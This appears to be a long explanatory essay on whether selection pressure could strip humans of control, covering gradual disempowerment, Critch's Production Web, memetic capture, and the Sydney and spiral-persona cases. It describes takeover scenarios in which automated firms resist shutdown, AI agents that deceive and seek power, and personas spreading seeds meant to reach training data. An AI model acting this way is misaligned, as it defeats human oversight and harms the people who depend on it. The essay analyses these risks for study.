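# Can humans lose control to selection pressure rather than to AI agents?

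## What selection, agency and loss of control mean

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) is the prospect that people will lose the ability to direct AI systems or, because of those systems, their own affairs. In most accounts, an AI system acquires a goal nobody intended and tries to keep people from interfering. Some researchers worry about another route, in which no AI system pursues a goal. People and organisations constantly copy business practices, beliefs, videos and AI models, and they copy some more than others. After enough rounds of copying, the practices and beliefs that have become common might leave people with very little say. Biologists call this kind of sorting "selection". Whether selection alone could take control away from humans depends heavily on what one means by selection, agency and control.

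Suppose the managers of an ordinary video platform want satisfied viewers and a steady income. The platform's ranking algorithm only estimates how likely each viewer is to click on each video and puts the likeliest at the top. Thousands of people make videos for the platform, and before they make the next one they look at what did well last month. If a startled face on the cover image draws a few extra clicks, the algorithm shows those videos more often. Other makers notice and copy them, and some of the makers who refuse lose their audience and give up. Five years later most covers have the face, and the videos themselves have perhaps changed in other ways that viewers say they dislike. The supply of videos has moved in one direction year after year, although no manager decided on this and each maker only wanted to be watched.

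### Selection

In selection, some variants become more common because they leave more copies, or last longer, than others. A variant is one version of anything that can differ and that people or machines can copy, such as a post, a business practice, a belief or an AI model. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit those differences. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) restates these conditions for things other than organisms and calls them variation, differential fitness and retention. Fitness here is the average number of copies that a variant leaves in the next round, regardless of its quality.

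The platform meets all three conditions. Covers vary, makers imitate earlier covers, and covers with startled faces attract more imitators. The drift would stop if any one of these conditions were missing. For instance, if makers never looked at last month's videos, they couldn't imitate the startled faces, however much viewers liked them.

Lewontin's conditions don't require genes or scarcity, though people often assume both are needed. The resemblance between parent and offspring can also come from culture. To show that scarcity isn't needed, Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population grows, although neither takes anything from the other. So selection could change the mix of videos on a platform with room for everyone's, just as it could on a crowded one.

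Later writers have found the summary a bit loose. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, works through several cases in which it goes wrong, and some of them matter outside biology:

- Copies can be poor. Parent and offspring only have to resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations would, so a clumsy imitation of a cover is good enough.
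- Speed counts as well as number. Imagine two types that each split into two, one of them every day and the other every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, yet the quick type doubles daily while the slow one grows by a factor of about 1.41. A style that a maker can imitate in an afternoon will outrun one that takes a month, even if both inspire the same number of imitations.
- Dying off is a borderline case. If one type merely dies faster and nobody reproduces, Godfrey-Smith is inclined to say that this is only a part of evolution by natural selection. The definition above is wider and counts it, because a firm that stays in business while its rivals fail changes what is common even if no one imitates it.

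Godfrey-Smith also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology, since preference and choice are causes in many cases of natural selection. The video platform therefore still counts as a case of selection, even though viewers choose what to click and makers choose what to imitate.

How fast can a small difference in copying work? Suppose that a calm post and an angry post start level, half of all posts each, and that in every round the angry kind leaves 1.2 copies for each copy of the calm kind. (Readers would do this by passing on six angry posts for every five calm ones, which is hardly a stampede.) The ratio between the two kinds multiplies by 1.2 each round, so after *t* rounds

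odds of angry to calm = 1.2^*t*, and the angry share = 1.2^*t* / (1 + 1.2^*t*).

After one round, angry posts make up about 55% of all posts, and after five, about 71%. After ten rounds the odds are 1.2^10, or about 6.2 to 1, which gives angry posts a share of about 86%. After twenty it is 97%. A smaller advantage mostly takes longer to have the same effect. At 1.05 copies to one, angry posts need about 37 rounds to reach 86%. These shares depend only on the ratio, so the number of calm posts may be growing the whole time. Lewontin does a similar calculation for evening primrose pollen. Pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with the other, and if nothing opposes it, the weaker version becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

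The example assumes that the ratio stays at 1.2 and that a post's spread doesn't depend on what surrounds it. These assumptions rarely hold for culture. Jansson (2026) argues in *The dynamics of cultural systems* that cultural traits spread in linked packages. Ripped jeans, for example, can suggest poverty, punk rebellion or casual trendiness, depending on the decade and the social setting. Similarly, an angry post might do well in one community and badly in another, or lose its advantage once everyone is angry. The ten-round calculation can't describe such cases, though the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between rounds, can. The calculation still shows that what is common can shift a lot without anyone having a strong preference.

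### Agents, and what "no agency" might mean

An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effects and would choose differently if it expected different effects. A flood and a burglar can both ruin a house, but only the burglar is an agent, because the burglar would go elsewhere if convinced that there was nothing inside worth taking.

Whether the ranking algorithm counts as an agent under this test depends on which effect is in question. If startled faces stopped drawing clicks, the algorithm would, after some retraining, stop putting them at the top, so it acts a little like an agent with respect to the next click. It doesn't act like one with respect to the supply of videos, because its calculation doesn't include how today's ranking affects that supply. The ranking would be the same whether it led to a platform full of startled faces in five years or to one with none. An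 algorithm designed to pick videos for their effect on how much a viewer watches over the coming year might show something less exciting today to build a habit, and it would then be an agent with respect to the viewer's habits.

The effects test is broader than the usual definition of an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task), defines an agent by its ability to plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Such a system would normally pass the effects test too, as would a person and arguably a company.

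Losing control with "no agency" involved could mean that no AI system pursues a goal, that no human intends the result, or that nothing involved even behaves as if it had a goal. The third reading is too strict, because selection that goes on for long enough tends to produce behavior that looks goal-directed, and excluding such behavior would settle the question by definition. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke has no plan, but selection has left it behaving as though it had one, and Hendrycks expects the same of AI systems. The video platform also looks from the outside as if it were hunting for startled faces.

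People are agents in every scenario that these writers discuss. Viewers click, managers sign contracts and ministers pass laws, all with some effect in mind. The question is therefore whether humans could lose control when no AI system is pursuing a goal that leads there and no human intends it. Either condition can hold without the other. A government that used a simple click predictor to bury its critics would intend the result without any goal-directed AI, and most people would call that misuse. In the standard takeover story, the AI system has the goal and its makers do not want the outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper mainly about AI and national security, describes a case that comes closer to meeting both conditions. Companies there replace human managers with AI "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority" but because a company that held back would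 fall behind.

### Losing control

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern control over the machine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined a breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Its report, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), takes loss of control to mean that humans cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". On either definition, the video platform is completely under control, because an engineer could switch off the ranking today.

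*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people could keep every off switch and still fail to get what they want, so humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. This seems a better starting point for a question about selection, because the official wording would make the answer no before anyone had looked at the evidence. But the definition is also very broad. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time, and if every frustrated goal counts, selection can clearly cause them, so what matters most is how bad the loss is.

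Bad outcomes can be divided into three grades. The mildest is harm, where people are worse off but could still change the process if they decided to. Viewers who dislike the startled faces suffer a small harm, but strictly speaking nobody has lost control as long as the company can alter the ranking.

The next grade is declining influence, where the means of correction still exist but achieve less each year. For example, the company might alter the ranking, lose viewers to a rival that hasn't, and change it back. A law could still bind both companies, but it gets harder to pass if politicians come to depend on the same feeds for votes. Some early evidence from individuals points this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower a few months after they began working with AI support. The same report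 calls the idea that many such losses of skill could add up to a society-wide change "highly speculative", and says that nobody yet has good methods for measuring it.

The gravest loss of control is irreversible disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could displace people step by step from the economy, culture and government. It defines disempowered people as those "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Disempowerment can be relative, where people may live well on investments or a basic income while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions, or absolute, where people struggle to get food and energy in an economy that looks rich on paper. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer use its resources for ends of its own choosing.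 Disempowerment that is broad, against people's interests and practically impossible to undo is a takeover-like outcome, even if no one took over.

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes two kinds of loss of control by their cause rather than their severity. Its 2026 edition deals mainly with active loss of control, in which AI systems use advanced capabilities to undermine human oversight. It describes passive loss of control as people losing control because AI is so widely used, through "over-reliance on AI for decision-making" or for other work that society depends on. The 2025 edition said more about the passive kind. People may delegate decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to supervise, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. That edition also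 noted that passive scenarios had received particularly little study.

Passive loss of control and selection overlap, but they are different things. A single ministry that trusted its software too much could lose control passively, even with no rivals and nothing being copied. Selection could also lead to active loss of control, if the AI systems that companies copy most turn out to be the ones that resist oversight.

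### Four views

Writers on the subject disagree about how far selection can reduce human control without help from AI agents, and they take roughly four positions.

- Competition is enough: firms and states that hand decisions to AI outgrow those that keep people in charge, until people have little left to decide, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.
- Culture is enough: once AI systems produce, filter and pass on much of what people read and believe, ideas can spread widely without doing the people who hold them any good.
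- Selection matters because it breeds agents: Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power, and sees the danger in what those agents then do.
- Misaligned agents are required: drift of the kind seen on the video platform can do harm, but people can correct it unless AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs act to stop them.

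## The view that competition between firms and states is enough

The idea that a market can sort firms without anyone steering it is much older than worries about AI. Economics textbooks of the 1940s assumed that firms choose whatever brings the most profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain. Each choice has a range of possible results, so a manager told to maximise profit doesn't know whether to choose a safe, modest return or a risky, larger one. Alchian thought economists could still predict a good deal, because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers intended.

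Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, although no traveller knew where the stations were or changed course.

Another of Alchian's examples is closer to AI. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already had few workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm therefore ends up with fewer workers per machine. The same reasoning applies if AI becomes cheap instead of wages rising, so an economy could shed people even if no manager ever decided to replace one.

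Alchian allows for the fact that real managers watch each other. They copy what successful firms seem to have in common, and because they copy it imperfectly, they sometimes find something better by accident. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection, which is close to the three conditions that Lewontin set out twenty years later.

Imitation can also spread mistakes. Alchian borrows a coin-tossing game from the mathematician Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. A firm that has prospered for decades may have been lucky in the same way, and its rivals would copy its methods anyway. Companies might hand decisions to AI because a lucky competitor did, even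 if the AI is no better than people at making them.

This does not mean that competition is always fierce, since a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. Alchian points out that somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Alchian also says that people act with purposes. Economists of different schools have since claimed the paper, and according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of its origins, mainstream economists read it as a defence of the maximising principle that Alchian had set aside. The paper supports the fairly modest claim that competition can have a predictable result nobody chose.

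### From Moloch to the ascended economy

Competition leads to a bad result only if the practice that helps a firm survive is one people would rather do without. Suppose one shop starts opening on Sundays and takes customers from its neighbours, who then open on Sundays too. Each shop ends up selling about as much as before, but no shopkeeper has a day off. Traps like this can persist even if everyone in them hates them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, calls them Moloch, after an ancient god.

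Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes an extreme version of this idea. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in the technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program, each time because doing so is more profitable. Later an automated fund buys the shares, and the only customers left are other automated companies that need batteries for their lorries, so the company keeps growing without benefiting any human.

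Alexander's difficulty with this is that the first companies had to sell to people and the next ones to those companies, so every chain of orders should end with a human customer and every chain of ownership with a human shareholder. An economy without people would need a closed loop, such as a steel company and a mining-robot company that trade their products with each other. Alexander thinks such a loop could only form by accident, though small mismatches between what one layer of companies wants and what the next delivers might also add up over a hundred layers. Alexander ends the essay doubting that any of this will happen, because a superintelligent AI would probably come out of a laboratory first.

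By the end of the essay, the companies are agents. They look for loopholes in the law, and Alexander worries about them for much the same reasons that people worry about any superintelligent AI with the wrong goal. Competition explains how they gained control, but the worst of the damage comes from what they then decide to do.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Critch (2021) counts both of Alexander's ideas as forerunners and tries to identify what such cases have in common. Critch calls each a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out its steps.

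A group of people walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the way for the rest, and it hardly matters who they are. Critch adds that if you wanted to keep one person away from the restaurant, it might be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

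According to Critch, a control loop probably makes a process robust by keeping it on course, just as a thermostat brings a room back to the same temperature after someone opens a window. In an economy, competitive pressure can act as the control loop. If a firm slows down to keep people in charge, it loses orders to faster firms, and production as a whole speeds up again. The pressure is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Critch advises against thinking of the process as an agent, and doesn't regard all such processes as bad. A race among AI companies to cut safety standards would be harmful, while competition to find better ways of regulating AI might protect people.

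Critch's example for states is a war. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if attacked. In one version the systems launch the retaliation themselves, and in the other, human officers watch the screens under orders to retaliate. In both versions a system malfunctions and everyone dies. A faulty sensor could cause this even if the AI had no goals, so the story depends less on AI agents than Alexander's does. But it has little to do with selection, since nobody copies anything, and Critch accepts that one could also call it an accident.

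### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies turn it into "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow and internal communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can also direct their staff and settle some of their quarrels. Companies that hold back from using it start to fall behind their competitors, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

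The most automated companies can close deals faster than anyone else. They increasingly trade with each other, and together they cover materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing, so this "production web" can eventually run without any input from other companies. One of them then builds a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

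For a while people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies switch from banks, which are too slow, to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts don't stop the companies, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, but by then people depend on the companies' plants, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies use up the farmland, the drinking water and finally the oxygen.

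Critch tells two more versions of the story with some details changed, and humanity dies out in all three. In the second, the software replaces engineers first, and one of the companies automates management later. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When people call for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them to survive.

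Critch wrote all three versions to end the same way, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence. They are more useful for testing objections to the first story. Someone who thinks that banks would adapt, for instance, would also need to explain why that would have helped in the third version. All three versions assume that much of the economy always moves to the most efficient arrangement, which one reader of the post found hard to believe.

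All three also start with planning software. Software that chooses business decisions for their expected profit passes the effects test, so it is an agent, and by the end whole companies of such software are making deals and guarding their plants. The Production Web therefore shows that no single agent has to be to blame. It doesn't show that agents are unnecessary, and Critch doesn't claim that it does. In the definition of an agent-agnostic process, agents still carry out the steps, though it matters little which agents do. Critch also accepts both "the aggregate behavior of numerous agents" and competitive pressure as fair descriptions of what destroyed humanity in the scenario.

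Much of the first half would probably work with simpler tools. If a program only estimated the profit from each option and a hurried manager approved the top one, the company would get much the same edge over slower rivals. The second half is harder to do without agents, because something has to prevent the shutdown once people want one. In the third version, dependence on the companies might be enough to prevent it, if closing them would leave millions of people without food.

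### Economies and states that need people less

The Production Web explains why companies might automate, but says less about why people are reasonably safe now. Kulveit and colleagues put this question at the centre of an argument with six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by steering them on purpose, as voters and consumers do, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
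3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence get weaker.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively and make matters worse.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people end up disempowered, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

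The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has made up about 60% for over a century. (The figures overlap because one measures what people spend and the other what they earn.) People buy most of what the economy produces, and they can afford it mainly because they are paid to produce it. Someone who wants a coffee can get one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want to be paid, and none of them has to care about the customer.

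These figures show that the economy needs people, but they don't show that it treats people well because it needs them. Plantation owners needed slaves, but that need gave slaves very little protection. Being needed seems to help people mostly when they can quit, strike or shop elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on people, but argue that this reliance set a limit, because a system that couldn't meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An economy run by machines might not have that limit.

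Earlier machines displaced workers too, but they mostly took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the sums, and a person still has to know which sums are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement as well, and if it can't, much of their argument fails. Assuming it can, they describe four reasons why firms would stop relying on people:

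- Competitive pressure: a company that insists on human approval for every investment decides more slowly, and perhaps worse, than one that doesn't. How much this costs it is an open question.
- Scalability: a human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Investors therefore prefer businesses that run on AI.
- Governance gaps: an employer has to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for a person, and follow safety rules, but faces few comparable costs for software. In effect the law subsidises the replacement.
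- Anticipatory disinvestment: a student who expects software to do most bookkeeping in ten years has a reason to study something else, and employers have less reason to train bookkeepers. Ten years later there may be too few of them left, and the software looks indispensable.

The last of these can start before AI is good at the job. It also depends less on selection than the others do, because everybody can act on the same forecast without copying anyone.

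A similar argument applies to states, which have always needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted educated workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that depend on oil revenue as a warning of what happens when states need their people less. A government with oil money doesn't have to tax its citizens much, and the citizens have less influence over it. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect in countries without oil.

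Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, so a government has to be careful about how it treats the population they come from. It would have less to fear if its forces were automated, and with good enough surveillance it might stop a protest before it began. Governments also have ordinary reasons to automate, since AI could make administration cheaper and, unlike human officials, wouldn't take bribes or build up a following. Competing states may feel they have little choice, since a country that keeps people in charge of its defence could fall behind one that doesn't.

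The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, and people still vote, but the politicians they vote for rely on AI for advice and even to draft laws. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy, or if markets stop supplying necessities because other customers pay better. The law might also become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

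Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the state could protect people from the economy, or that voters could restrain the state. The economy and the state influence each other, which can harm people as easily as help them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway governments and public opinion. Protecting people in one area can also weaken them in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people wouldn't starve, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. Culture might move people to resist, but companies and governments can influence culture too. A country that gave up some of the gains from AI to keep its citizens in control would also risk losing ground to countries that didn't.

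These feedback loops all push in the same direction. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out loops that would slow the process, such as organised resistance. The objection is fair, because people who lose their jobs or see their votes count for less still have many years to resist before the process is complete.

### Tools with owners

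Kulveit and colleagues go further than Critch on agents. They think humans could lose influence without "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", simply because people and institutions follow their own incentives. This is plausible for the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone does, important work could drift away from those values even while people are still involved in all of it.

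The later stages are less clear, because Kulveit and colleagues describe AI systems that sound like agents: they command resources, outcompete people for land and perhaps even own themselves. One could describe the same events with AI systems as tools, but those tools would have owners. If a few shareholders used software to buy up the farmland, most people would lose control but the shareholders would not. Kulveit and colleagues treat that kind of concentration of power in human hands as a separate danger.

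Tools alone could disempower everyone only if competition also constrained their owners. The owners could still give any order they liked, but one who told the company to put people first would soon lose out to one who didn't. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that goes against the advice of its AI systems and watches the share price plummet. Formal ownership may not matter much if everyone with power would lose that heavily by going against the software. Owners can still change course if the losses would be small, or if they can agree to bear them together.

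## The view that culture can come to spread without serving people

Whether owners and voters would want to change course depends partly on what they believe and value, and they learn most of that from other people. Some writers fear that AI could take over much of this teaching. The ideas that spread best might then do little for the people who hold them.

### Why ideas have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, customs, values and every kind of art and media. They treat each of these as a variant that can spread or die out, an approach Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed in the 1980s. Some variants, such as recipes, money and ways of settling quarrels, spread because they help people. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or by force. Both kinds need a host, which is whatever stores a variant and passes it on.

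Until recently, only people could host cultural variants, and this limited how harmful a variant could be. It had to appeal to individuals in some way, or nobody would adopt it. It also couldn't do too much damage to the community that sustained it, because customs tend to disappear when their communities fail.

The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members gave up sex, show how this works. They had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, but they could grow only by converting adults and taking in orphans, and only a handful remain today. Their chair designs have spread much more successfully because people can copy them without becoming celibate.

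Kulveit and colleagues compare the way culture has served people with the welfare of animals. Natural selection doesn't favour comfort for its own sake, but most animals avoid injury and enjoy eating, because the ones that didn't left fewer young. In the same way, culture may have served people reasonably well as a by-product of depending on them. People also steer culture on purpose, through schools, criticism and rules about what platforms allow.

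Neither limit is strict. Something can appeal to people and still kill them, as cigarettes do. Group survival is an even cruder test, because it removes a custom only after the custom has done enough harm to make a community collapse. It also requires rival communities with different customs, and there might be fewer of those if everyone relied on the same few AI models.

It can even be hard to say what counts as harm, because culture shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made little sense to most people in history. They think one can still ask whether people fare well under a given culture, and this is surely right for extreme cases.

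### When a host need not be a person

An AI model can now write a song, and other AI systems can choose who hears it and discuss it with the listeners afterwards. The printing press and the camera changed how culture spread, but people still had to take part at every step. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually replace people at all of these steps.

On this view, people are likely to welcome much of what AI brings to culture. A chatbot offers patience and affection that many people can't easily get from anyone else. Machine-made stories are cheap and can suit a single reader's taste. Once your friends do much of their talking and joking through AI, avoiding it also gets lonely.

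Appeal to individuals would then matter less. A variant might spread because AI models find it easy to understand and pass on, whether or not any person likes it. People who make things for social media already cater to the quirks of ranking algorithms, and they might one day cater to an audience made up mostly of AI systems. But as long as the culture eventually reaches a person, something has to appeal to that person. This constraint disappears completely only for culture that passes from machine to machine, and it isn't obvious why such culture would hurt people who never see it. To hurt them, it would have to change what the machines do. For example, AI agents that manage people's savings might pick up a hostile ideology from other agents.

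The survival of a group could also matter less to whether its culture spreads. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers would eventually have no one left to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems could keep such an ideology going, it could do far more damage before it died out.

This is the boldest part of the argument. For now, people supply the electricity, chips and repairs that AI models need, so an ideology that ruined those people would soon lose its AI hosts too. That would change only if the economy could run without people, as the competition view predicts. Culture could do a lot of harm before then, but it probably couldn't outlast everyone by itself.

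Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures are marginal in the states where they live. Human culture could end up like this, with more good art than before but little influence over what most people (or most AI systems) see and believe. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would obviously be bad in itself, but they worry that with less influence, people would find it harder to keep harmful ideologies in check.

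### A faster culture

AI could also speed up cultural change. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as a separate danger because it could cause problems even if people remained the only audience. Platforms already test versions of their content to see which holds attention best. With AI, they could produce and test far more versions, and so find people's weaknesses sooner.

In the earlier example, angry posts came to dominate within ten rounds. If each round takes a month, teachers and journalists have most of a year to notice, but if each round takes an hour, the change happens overnight.

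Over a few decades, people have learned to be warier of spam, online radicalisation and the pull of social media. Kulveit and colleagues call such learned defences "cultural antibodies". These take time to develop, and new hazards could arrive faster than people learn to recognise them. Faster copying would also weaken the limit that group survival places on harmful ideas. A community would still take years or generations to fail, so a harmful idea could go through many more rounds of copying before that failure stopped it from spreading.

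Warnings can also travel faster, though, and speed doesn't favour harmful ideas in particular. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread among AI agents because each agent that adopts one tries to pass it on. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. People rarely follow advice that reliably, so AI hosts may be easier to protect than human ones in this respect, at least if someone thinks to add the warning in time.

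### Memetic capture

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, builds on Kulveit and colleagues and gives the cultural danger a name. ("Memetic" comes from "meme", the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation.) In memetic capture, AI gradually takes over the work of producing, choosing, passing on and arguing about culture. In the end culture no longer mainly serves people or responds to what they want, and people can no longer tell that this has happened. Sahoo describes three ways in which AI displaces people:

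- Production: AI systems make stories, images, music and commentary more cheaply than people do, and tailor them to each customer. Human writers and musicians lose both income and audience.
- Selection: algorithms decide which ideas and styles reach which people. People still watch and read, but have less say in what becomes common.
- Participation: AI companions, therapists, tutors and debating partners take the place of the people with whom someone would otherwise have talked things over.

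Sahoo considers the last of these the most profound, because people work out what they value partly by talking to others. A teenager who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend may get good advice. But if most teenagers do this, most of their generation's advice about friendship will no longer come from people who have had friends.

The claim that people wouldn't notice is the most troubling part of the diagnosis and the hardest to test. Someone who loses a job knows it, but someone whose tastes have shifted just wants different things. People who say they are happy with their culture may be well served by it, or AI may have changed what they want. But people have complained for years about social media, Sahoo's closest precedent, so the change would probably be only partly hidden. Some of the displacement could also be measured without relying on how people feel. Sahoo suggests tracking,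 among other things, how much of their social time people spend with other people.

Sahoo also claims that AI takes part in culture as an autonomous agent and not merely as a tool, and calls this distinction decisive. The distinction is weak under the effects test. A model that writes a love song on request picks words that fit the request, and it would write the same song whether a million people or no one would hear it. It therefore isn't an agent with respect to musical taste, just as the ranking algorithm wasn't one with respect to the supply of videos. Sahoo's own examples also make the distinction less clear, because they include recommendation algorithms both among the older technologies that shaped human culture without replacing people and as the main cause of displacement in selection.

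*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes AI as a generator, transmitter and gatekeeper of culture. One of its examples is a famous move, unlike anything in human play, that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo was an agent in pursuing a win, but it had no goal for how people would play Go afterwards. People could still learn from the move.

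The three displacements therefore depend on whether a person is still needed to make, choose or discuss a song, not on the claim about agency. This helps the view that culture is enough, because an argument that relied on autonomous agents would be hard to distinguish from the usual worries about AI.

Han and colleagues point out that people also select among AI models, which the three displacements leave out. Companies train models on human ratings, and customers stop using the ones they dislike. Human taste therefore still shapes what the models produce, although it may be expressed through hurried ratings.

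### Sydney

Kulveit and colleagues, like Sahoo, give the Sydney character as an early example of content that spread partly through AI models. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that long conversations could bring out a moody, defensive character called Sydney that professed love for some users and threatened others. Users posted the conversations online and newspapers wrote about them. This text then became available as training data for later models.

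According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting now make models from other companies behave like Sydney, including Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released the following year. Companies usually adjust their commercial products to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small, and suggest only that Sydney may be an early example of a cultural variant that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

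Sahoo goes further and says that the AI training loop spread Sydney, rather than humans. This doesn't fit the events well, because users coaxed the character out for entertainment, journalists wrote about it because people wanted to read about it, and engineers collected the text. Models can also imitate Sherlock Holmes after training on text about him, and nobody takes this as a sign that Holmes is spreading. Sydney would be spreading in the relevant sense only if earlier Sydney conversations made later ones more common, and the companies' adjustments tend to make them less common. The case does show that a chatbot's odd behaviour can reach later chatbots through the news.

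### Spiral personas

A larger case followed two years later, when some people came to believe that their chatbot had awakened. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) collects examples. Nearly all of these people had been using ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. The chatbot would take on a persona, a character it kept up through a conversation, and write at length about consciousness, recursion and above all spirals. Lopez calls these characters "spiral personas".

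The cases tended to follow the same course. In April 2025 a user with an ordinary Reddit account would announce the persona's awakening. By May the user was posting long manifestos on the persona's behalf, and by June the two usually had a project, such as campaigning for AI rights or starting an online community. By July many users had stopped writing their own posts, and pairs of personas held long conversations while their users copied the messages back and forth.

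Two of the projects matter most for selection. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and made "spores", files that describe a particular persona in enough detail to restore it later. Lopez tried a few seeds and found that about half worked, even on the newer ChatGPT 5. Many of the manifestos were openly meant to get into the training data of future models.

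Lopez found these cases by searching by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites, partly in case an AI assistant sabotaged the search. The results are good evidence that such personas existed, that users passed seeds around and that the same themes kept coming up. They are also fairly good evidence about timing, because public posts carry dates. Lopez found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, and then a sudden burst at the start of April, a few days after OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

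The posts can't show how common any of this was, because they come only from people who chose to write about their chatbots in public. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so even ten thousand cases would be about one user in 19,000. The same selection could distort Lopez's list of risk factors, which includes heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. These traits may instead be typical of people who post a lot about spirals, and Lopez had no comparison group.

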